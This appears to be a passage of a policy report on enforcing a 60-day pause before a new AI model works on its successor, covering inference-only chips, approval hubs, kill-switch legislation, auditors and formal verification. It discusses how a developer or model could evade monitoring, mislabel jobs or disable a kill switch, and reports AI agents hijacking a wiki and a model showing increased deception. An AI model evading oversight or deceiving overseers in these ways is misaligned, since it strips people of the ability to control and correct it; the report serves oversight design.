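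Buyers now have good reason to avoid a chip tied to one model, because better models keep appearing. When AMD agreed to buy Taalas, which makes such chips, analysts told Network World that they suited only stable, high-volume work (*AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*). Taalas can update a model by changing two of the chip's metal layers, but only before the chip leaves the factory. The Berkeley paper argues that a pause would remove much of this disadvantage, since customers would no longer expect a better model within months.

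### What the hardwired pause assumes

The plan depends on a concentrated supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, if each can verify the other's compliance. Fithian thinks that without both countries, controls could slow a determined superpower but would have much more trouble stopping it. He also acknowledges that the verification tools are unfinished.

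He is optimistic because inspectors would be looking for a large violation. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A cheater would have to pretend that a similar number of chips were doing something else that whole time. Businesses also declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes, which would help inspectors find the chips.

That advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that a run like Astra's needs 100,000 chips today and that efficiency doubles every year of a ten-year pause:

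100,000 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 98 chips

If efficiency doubled only every three years, the same run would need about 10,000 chips, which, unlike 98, would be hard to hide. The authors say the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. A pause would probably slow that improvement by preventing large experiments, but existing models could keep looking for better training methods on inference-only chips. Scher points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident of preventing such research only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

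*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), asks whether every such policy has a "breakdown point", a size of training run below which governments can't enforce it. That point matters more each year for the hardwired pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that if compute keeps growing while both sides obey a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Inference-only chips would reduce this problem, because most of the new compute couldn't train anything. The remaining danger would be old chips that inspectors had missed.

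Other objections concern what happens if the pause succeeds. The Berkeley authors themselves warn that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The hardwired pause partly answers Amodei's worry, since it would bind China too, but only if China agrees to it.

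Inference-only chips would be far too restrictive for the 60-day rule, which lets developers train a successor during the waiting period as long as people and older models do the work.

### When the connection fails

Suppose the link between the 60-day agency and a developer's approval hub goes down for five days. Until the link returns, a fail-closed hub blocks every research job by the new model, including safety tests the agency would have allowed. A fail-open hub lets the jobs run, so a developer could break the rule by cutting the link.

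A grace period is a compromise in which the hub keeps accepting jobs for a set time after it loses contact, then refuses them. The hub could also slow the model down instead of stopping it. The table compares these designs, assuming that the violator cuts the link at the start of the 60 days and never restores it.

| Design | Lawful research lost in a five-day outage | Most forbidden work a violator could do |
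|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed, no grace period | 5 days | None |
| One-day grace period, then a stop | 4 days | 1 day |
| One-day grace period, then 10% speed | 3.6 days | 6.9 days |
| Seven-day grace period, then a stop | None | 7 days |
| Fail-open | None | 60 days |

In this example, seven days of grace protects lawful research completely and gives the violator hardly more than the slowdown does. The slowdown would look better in a long outage, when a complete stop would end all safety research on the new model. The grace period should probably be about as long as the agency needs to send an inspector to check whether the fault is genuine. The agency would also have to limit the total grace in each waiting period, or a developer could restart the grace period by restoring the link for an hour every week.

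The harm from failing closed also depends on how much stops. If only the new model's research account closes, its developer can continue with older models, and customers notice nothing. If every chip stops, a software fault at the agency could shut down services that hospitals or banks use. The agency could therefore make research fail closed and customer services fail open. Monitoring software should keep running in either case, because switching it off makes it harder to see what the developer's remaining agents are doing.

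A partial slowdown can also be the intended penalty. The developer might lose half its research compute for a month but keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause, in which all compute goes to outside customers, would also let companies keep their income. The group means it as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

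The closest US bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, but it wouldn't make the systems stop automatically. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require the companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

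The power to order a shutdown is separate. The Secretary must first determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. Without that determination, the company can carry on. After making it, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, which the company must carry out as soon as practicable, even if it appeals.

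Supporters quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argue that no law now guarantees a company can shut down a malfunctioning model. That is a reasonable case for the first half of the bill, since an order is useless if nobody can carry it out. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch.

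Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company that earns more than that from its model would keep more revenue by ignoring the order than it would pay in fines. The government could also ask a court to intervene, but that takes another decision.

The bill's limited coverage is a larger problem for the 60-day rule. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face in July began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The definitions therefore may not cover the incident that prompted the bill. They also would not cover a developer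 that privately used a new model to build its successor.

The rival Frontier Act would reach further into development. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could act before any harm occurred, but an official would still have to decide to do so.

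On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers and covers AI risk, sees signs that kill switches might attract supermajorities in both chambers.

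### Stolen keys, sabotage and coercion

A thief with the agency's signing key could license forbidden work, and one with the key to a remote kill switch could shut down lawful users. One remedy is to divide control of the key among several holders. If signing requires any three of five holders, a thief has to compromise three of them. Short-lived licences limit the damage, and chips need a secure way to accept a replacement key. Salfeld-Nebgen's separate sources also help, because one stolen key can falsify only one condition.

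Sabotage could come from an outsider who attacks the agency's computers, or from a developer or model that tampers with the check. Backup servers and a grace period protect lawful work from outside attacks. To guard against tampering, the agency needs inspections, seals on the hardware, and a way to cut the power that doesn't pass through any system the model can reach.

The key holder could also misuse its power. A government might withhold licences to punish a company for its politics, or a country that licensed foreign data centres might threaten their owners during a trade dispute. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would increase the risk of permanent tyranny unacceptably. The agency can reduce the danger by publishing its conditions for renewal and having software renew every licence unless there is a recorded finding against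 the developer. Dividing the key also helps, but if three of five signatures are required, any three holders can still block a licence by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures would make theft harder but would let any two holders block every licence.

None of these measures covers the chips already in use that have no licence check. Governments could register those chips, keep them in monitored data centres and replace them over time. If rival states didn't trust the monitoring, the last resort described in *The Closing Window* (2026) is to switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. That requires no new hardware, but the owners would also lose the income from running existing models, which makes restraint far more expensive. The 60-day agency could start with an approval hub, which is cheaper because it runs on ordinary servers. Until the agency had better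 hardware, it would have to rely on inspectors and whistleblowers to find any research that bypassed the hub.

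## Who runs the system and who can overrule it

The people who control an approval hub can stop a developer's research, and those who write the automated auditor's instructions largely decide which research counts as forbidden. This report has so far described the 60-day agency as a national regulator. A legislature could instead give the work to licensed private verifiers, evaluators inside the companies, or an international body.

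### Four possible operators

A government agency can have the strongest legal powers, because a statute can let it demand records, inspect buildings and order a company to stop. But it is also exposed to politics, because the government that runs it may buy the developers' models or want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. A president who disliked a finding against a favoured company could now replace the people who made the finding.

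Independent verification organisations resemble the licensed private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball proposed several competing private bodies because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough.

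AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most such schemes the developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Bond ratings had a similar flaw before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk. That works for harms an insurer can afford to cover. It would be less useful for the 60-day rule, because breaking the rule may cause no insured loss, and no insurer could cover the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent.

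Embedded evaluators would see the most, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them. But an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to soften criticism of it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that some evaluators watch what they say so that companies will admit them again. Anthropic has endorsed one remedy, in which companies and governments would pay evaluators from a shared fund. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to admit several groups, give them the same access as internal safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish.

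An international body would be useful mainly where a rule has to bind rival states. A national 60-day rule wouldn't stop a foreign developer from using its new model immediately. The body's inspectors could go only where the treaty allowed, and they would usually have to report violations to governments that might not act.

| Operator | Access | Funding | Legal power | Main conflict of interest |
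|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Whatever the statute allows | Taxes or fees | Orders, fines, licences | The government may favour or punish particular companies |
| Licensed private verifier | Set by contract or licence | Usually the developer | Can refuse certification | Depends on the developer for income |
| Embedded evaluator | Continuing and close to that of staff | The developer, or a shared fund | None without a law behind it | Wants to keep its access |
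| International body | Set by treaty | Member states | Can report, and sometimes recommend penalties | The states it inspects also pay for it |

A legislature could combine these. For example, embedded evaluators could check that the developer's logs are complete, while the agency keeps the power to restart the 60 days. If the law rather than the company guaranteed the evaluators' access, they would have less to fear from writing an unwelcome report.

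### What the law provides now

California enacted two laws on private auditing on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating verification organisations. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent their work, hide conflicts of interest or neglect security. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

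SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have offered companies more in return for certification. Under one version, a court hearing an injury claim would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether California should require the most powerful developers to host embedded evaluators.

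Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). These summaries cover the stage at which a new model could work on its successor. But an annual audit is too slow to enforce a 60-day wait, because the auditor might discover a violation months after the successor was finished.

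The European Commission has the strongest powers of the bodies now in place. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model a developer uses only for its own research could fall outside it.

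The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, with a presidential appointee to oversee the arrangement. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, though a company that did so would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

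None of these measures provides for an automated decision. A Californian verifier could use an automated auditor, since applicants under SB 813 are asked to describe their technologies and methods, but the software's findings alone would have no consequences for a developer. Commission officials must likewise adopt a decision before a company has to withdraw a model. An agency would need a new law to let software restart the 60 days.

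### What would make an automated decision lawful

The requirements differ between countries, but a court reviewing an automated halt would probably look for the following:

- Delegated authority. A statute gives the agency power to order the halt and allows it to act through software.
- Notice. The developer knows the rule beforehand and learns of the finding in time to respond.
- Reasons. The agency explains the finding, and the explanation reflects how the system reached it.
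- Appeal. Someone with power to reverse the halt hears the developer's case.
- A responsible official. A named person answers for the decision and for the system behind it.

How much procedure the developer gets, and when, depends on what it stands to lose. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. Under that approach, software might freeze a research account for a day before the developer gets a hearing, but restarting the whole 60 days would require one first.

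Giving reasons is the hardest requirement for a language model to meet. Caputo warns that a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove its output. He proposes requiring explanations to cite particular evidence, checking those citations against the record, and testing the stated reasons on similar cases. If the 60-day agency's auditor gave a missing research plan as its reason for flagging a job, the agency could add the plan and see whether the auditor still flagged the job.

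Caputo would also require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, error rates, known weaknesses and changes, and name the people responsible for it. Suppose an agency updates its auditor, and the share of training-data edits that it flags rises from 2% to 10%. Developers can now do less under the safety exemption, even though its wording is the same. Caputo would treat this as a change to the rule itself, so the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect.

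Courts would then practise what he calls "deference to audit". If the agency had documented, tested and monitored its auditor, and obtained independent verification, a judge would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable. A developer could still win by showing a specific flaw. Judges would not have to evaluate a neural network, but the result would depend on what the system's examiners thought to test.

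Two other recent Supreme Court rulings would limit an American agency. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a court could define "safety research" itself and force the agency to rewrite its auditor's instructions. *Jarkesy* (2024) moved some civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to jury trials in court, so an automatic fine might be harder to defend than an automatic hold on a permit.

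Congress could also approve the system before anyone used it. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes this for the government functions most open to abuse, such as prosecutions and domestic intelligence. A law would ban advanced AI from those functions by default. To use it, the president would submit a description of the system, its test results, its permitted users and its safeguards, and Congress would vote on an exception. Narrow AI systems and prototype testing would not need a separate vote.

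O'Keefe compares the process to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as who leads the department. His list of candidate functions doesn't include AI regulation, and he would exempt many agencies entirely. But there is a good case for adding a system that can read every frontier developer's research records and halt their work.

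O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, and proposes a congressional office of AI experts with separate majority and minority staffs. He would also let Congress authorise routine changes, such as security fixes, in advance. Advance authorisation matters for the 60-day agency, which might have to replace its auditor several times a year to keep up with the models it examines. If each replacement needed a vote, the agency would often be using an outdated auditor.

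### Robodebt and MiDAS

In 2016 the Australian government began to automate its search for welfare overpayments, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported no income. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

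Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government claimed unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion when he approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

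Several reviews failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit social security law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but didn't resolve whether the method was legal. Tribunal members rejected it in individual appeals, but the tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the department neither challenged them nor stopped using the method on other people. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. An audit of the software's calculations would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the rule it applied.

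For almost two years from October 2013, MiDAS, the fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency, could accuse a claimant, decide the case and impose a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum on its own. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. According to figures that IEEE Spectrum published in 2018, 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had taken some part.

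The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But about 9,900 of the cases with human involvement were still false accusations. The 60-day agency's auditor could also make false accusations if it treated missing logs as proof of a violation, since a developer may lose logs through an ordinary fault. Unlike most of the people Robodebt and MiDAS accused, frontier developers have lawyers to contest such a finding. The agency would probably learn of its errors sooner as a result, but the lawyers would also contest its correct findings.

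### When a human veto is real

An official has a real veto only if they have time to read the evidence, know enough to understand it, and won't be punished for disagreeing. Otherwise they may approve whatever the software recommends, a habit known as automation bias. Caputo suggests looking for this habit in the official's record. An official who approves cases faster than anyone could read them isn't reviewing them, and one who never rejects a recommendation probably isn't either.

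In the earlier example, which had two auditors with independent errors, 28 cases a month reached the officials and 10 of them were false alarms. A careful official should therefore reject roughly a third. One who confirmed all 28, month after month, would almost certainly be approving cases without reading them. But an official could also reject 10 cases at random, so a plausible rejection rate doesn't prove that the official is careful. To check, the agency could have a colleague decide some of the same cases without seeing the original decision, and investigate if the two disagreed often.

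Caputo would also make officials write their own reasons in the most serious cases instead of clicking to agree. Some experimental evidence supports this. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

Officials can misuse a veto as well as fail to use it. If a minister can dismiss an official for confirming a finding against a favoured company, the minister controls the veto in practice. The agency should therefore record who overruled each finding and why, and an outside body should be able to read that record. The official also needs to understand the research, which will become harder as AI does more of it and the developer's own staff understand less of it.

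### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to keep that understanding from disappearing. Auditors would examine the people responsible for a piece of research, as follows:

1. Selection. Auditors with long-term access follow the developer's projects and pick a contribution, such as a new training method. They choose some because they are important or show signs of weak review, and others at random. They study the code and records before telling the staff.
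2. Oral examination. At short notice, the staff attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
3. Grade. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can.
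4. Pause. After a failure, the developer stops work on the contribution and holds back any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures can cost a team its permission to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.
5. Appeal. A review board, which could be a regulator, hears any objection. It relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that staff can't study in the meantime and claim they knew the answers all along. The pause stays in force until the board rules.

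A small random sample of audits can reveal a widespread problem, as it can when inspectors re-run parts of a training run. If the staff would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so the auditors would have to rely more on warning signs, such as a large change that nobody commented on.

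The 60-day agency could also use an oral examination to test a claim to the safety exemption. Suppose the developer claims that the new model was doing safety research when it rewrote its successor's training filter on day 12. An engineer who directed the work should be able to explain what risk it addressed and why the filter had to change. If nobody can, the agency has a reason to doubt the claim, one it couldn't have found in the logs. The agency could also question its own officials this way about the findings they confirm.

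Bodkin and colleagues found the fall in review comments mentioned earlier by analysing public code from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the months up to June 2026. Over that period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Formal reviews declined less, and about 80% of changes without detected AI use still received one. Among accounts that submit hundreds of changes in a quarter, the share of changes that received a formal review fell from about half to less than 30%, or to about 40% when the comparison used the same projects throughout.

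These figures fit the idea that people's attention hasn't grown along with the code. If output rises by 183% and reviewers write as many comments as before, comments per line fall to about 35% of their old level, close to what Bodkin and colleagues found. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever on far more code. The groups are imprecise, because much AI use leaves no trace. The paper identified only 42 high-volume accounts, and classed them by how much they submit, not by whether they use AI. Open-source projects may also differ from frontier companies.

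The paper also cites more direct evidence, from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well afterwards and, on average, weren't significantly faster. The experiments measured comprehension itself, but in programmers new to the tool, not experts directing their own research.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading standards immature. They suggest a pilot without binding penalties. Auditors would need as much expertise as the staff they examine, and most people who have it already work for a developer or hope to. The audits also slow research in proportion to what staff fail to understand, so competing companies would be tempted to make the questions easier. Bodkin and colleagues think that external rules binding all competitors would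 best protect against that.

### Power in the hands of whoever controls the system

Automated enforcement removes a check that human officials place on governments. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants restrain a government because they have their own values, must obey the law, and can be punished for breaking it. An inspector told to ignore an ally's data centre can refuse, resign or call a journalist, whereas an obedient AI system would do as instructed, for every company at once, and might hide the evidence.

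The 60-day agency's false alarms would make such abuse easier. In the earlier example, a single auditor wrongly flagged about 1,000 permitted jobs a month. A government could punish one developer without inventing a violation if it pursued the false flags against that developer and dismissed those against the others, and each decision would look defensible by itself.

Perfectly even-handed enforcement could be oppressive too. Participants in a 2025 workshop organised by the Institute for Law and AI discussed "perfect enforcement" as a risk of automation. Legislators often write broad rules because they expect officials to overlook trivial breaches, and software that punished every breach would make those rules much harsher. Under the 60-day rule, for example, a developer could lose two months because the new model corrected a spelling mistake in its successor's code.

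Dividing the signing keys guards only against misuse of the permits. A government could still change the auditor's instructions to make it find violations where it had found none before. Changes to the instructions and thresholds should also need several signatures, including at least one from someone the government can't dismiss.

Public logs would make selective enforcement easier to detect. The agency could publish the number of jobs, flags, confirmed findings and overruled findings for each developer, and keep the research details confidential. If officials confirmed 8 of 10 flags against one company and 1 of 10 against another, outsiders would know which decisions to question. The difference might have a legitimate explanation, so a court or legislative committee would still need to see the underlying cases.

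Rival auditors could examine those cases. O'Keefe's minority staff in Congress would have a political reason to find abuses that the governing party preferred to ignore, and a developer could submit its own auditor's analysis on appeal. The rivals would need access to the original logs, not just the agency's selection from them. They should also rely partly on people and simple programs, since AI auditors tend to make the same errors as each other.

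Expiry dates force a legislature to review what it has approved. O'Keefe suggests them for especially risky systems, and would let Congress make its approval lapse if the government ignored the required safeguards. Most major provisions of one draft federal AI bill would expire after three years, though the Cato Institute questions whether a regulatory system could last if so much of it ended so soon. Developers could also escape the rules by lobbying Congress to let them expire. The legislature could avoid this by putting an expiry date only on the software's power to halt research. If that power lapsed, the 60-day rule would stay in force, and an official would have to sign each order until the legislature renewed the automatic power.

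## What can be proved in advance and what cannot

Before a legislature lets software halt research, it will want evidence that the system works. An engineer, a judge and a minister could each say that they had verified the 60-day agency's system and mean different things. People use the word for at least four claims:

- The parts meet their specification. For example, the approval hub refuses every job that its rule tells it to refuse. Engineers reserve the word "verification" for checking this.
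- The specification serves its purpose. A 60-day wait gives people enough time to find out whether the new model is dangerous. Engineers call checking this "validation".
- The system works against an opponent. The agency still catches violations when a developer or a model tries to hide them.
- The institution acts on the result. When the auditor reports a violation by a powerful company, an official orders the halt.

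Any of these can be true while the others are false. Robodebt's software did what its designers specified, but the specification was unlawful. A system can also pass every ordinary test and then fail once people adapt to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while traffic stays the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. A developer racing to build a successor has a much stronger reason to adapt to automated oversight than those drivers have to adapt to the car.

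OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether institutions act on what they find. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes how the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed more deception than in the previous model. But The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident. In both cases the company detected the problem, and its managers decided how to respond.

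### Proof, test and track record

The agency can't support all parts of its system in the same way. The table gives the strongest support it could realistically obtain for each.

| Part | Strongest support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Code that counts the 60 days | Proof | Whether the register holds the right date |
| Signature checks on approvals | Proof, if the cryptography is sound | Whether someone has stolen a key |
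| Switch that stops the research account | Test | Whether anyone will use it in time |
| Completeness of the logs | Test and inspection | Work done outside the recorded systems |
| Automated auditor | Test | Violations unlike those in the tests |
| Decisions on the safety exemption | Test against cases that experts have decided | Cases on which experts disagree |
| Officials' willingness to halt a developer | Track record | Pressure greater than any they have faced |
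| Sixty days being long enough | Track record, which doesn't exist yet | Dangers that take longer to find |

A good test result for one part of an oversight system can give a misleading impression of the whole. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a command, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An agency could check that figure by sending stop commands at random times, but in a real incident about an hour could pass before anyone sent the command. Under the procedure described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before the company expected them to pause the work.

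### A proof about the 60-day clock

A formal proof derives a property of a program from its code and a list of assumptions, in steps that another program can check mechanically. Suppose that the approval hub records times in seconds. When the new model asks to work on its successor, the hub looks up *end*, the time at which training finished according to the register, and reads *now* from its own clock. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the code grants access only if:

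now ≥ end + 5,184,000

The agency wants to prove that the hub never grants access before 60 days have really passed. It needs three assumptions:

1. The register never gives a time earlier than the true end of training.
2. The hub's clock never runs ahead of the true time.
3. The computer does the arithmetic correctly and runs the code as written, and the model has no way round the hub.

If the hub grants access, the code ensures that *now* is at least 5,184,000 seconds (60 days) later than *end*. The true time is no earlier than *now*, and the true end of training is no later than *end*, so at least 60 days have passed since training actually ended. This argument holds for every possible date, not only the dates that somebody tests.

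That difference can matter even in one line of code. An old format for storing times uses 32 bits and can't count past 19 January 2038. If a model finished training in December 2037, adding 60 days would exceed the limit, and the total would wrap round to a large negative number. The comparison would then be true immediately, so the hub would grant access on day 0. A tester who tried only dates in the next few years would miss this fault. Testing every pair of 32-bit times, at a billion pairs a second, would take almost 600 years. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck at the addition and have to change the format to complete it.

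Because the hub also admits safety research that an official has approved, the agency can prove only that no job gets through unless 60 days have passed or an official has signed for it. Suppose an official approves a job described as a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, but on day 12 the new model uses it to rewrite its successor's training filter. The developer has broken the rule, but the hub has met its specification and the proof is still valid. The code records "safety research" as a yes-or-no field, and nothing checks that the field matches what the job does.

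To extend the proof to the job's purpose, the agency would need a mathematical definition of safety research. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept, such as harm, is bound to be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits instead. The agency could similarly limit what an exempt job can modify. If no exempt job can write to the successor's code or training data, a mislabelled job can't change the filter. The agency could prove that the hub applies this limit, but the developer's staff could still read the job's results and change the filter themselves.

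### Why no program can check every program

Some researchers argue that the difficulty goes deeper than writing a good definition. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this result, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, to show that no program can decide whether every other program will harm people:

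1. Assume that such a harm checker exists and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T, running in isolation so that it can't harm anyone. Write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the harm checker can't exist.

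The same reasoning works if "improves the successor" replaces "harms people". Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, generalises it to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide in every case whether a program has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

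Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that must give a correct yes or no about every program. An agency can allow its checker a third answer, "don't know", and refuse any program the checker can't clear. The agency will then refuse some harmless programs, but the checker never has to approve a harmful one. The theorem also applies only to what programs do, not to how they are written. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains a loop or a command that opens a network connection, and the agency could require the hub's programmers to avoid both in the code that makes the decision. The clock code has no loops, so it always finishes, and a proof can cover every path through it.

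Alfonseca and colleagues considered restrictions like these and accept that formal verification works for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it useless for a superintelligence, because a system limited to such programs couldn't solve the problems people want it for. That is a good objection to verifying the AI model itself. The theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, but this helps little in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a six-state Turing machine (a very simple mathematical model of a computer) that halts only after more than 10^36,534 steps, too many for anyone to find out what it does by running it.

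However, the agency has to verify the hub, which can be simple even if the model isn't. The same principle applies to records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat auditability as something developers have to build into a system, through accessible logs and traceable data and decisions. If an agency accepts whatever records a developer keeps, they may be impossible to check for reasons unrelated to computability.

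### Guarantees about the physical world

The proof about the clock relies on assumptions about the developer's staff, buildings and other computers. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover much more of the world. Their "guaranteed safe" AI combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

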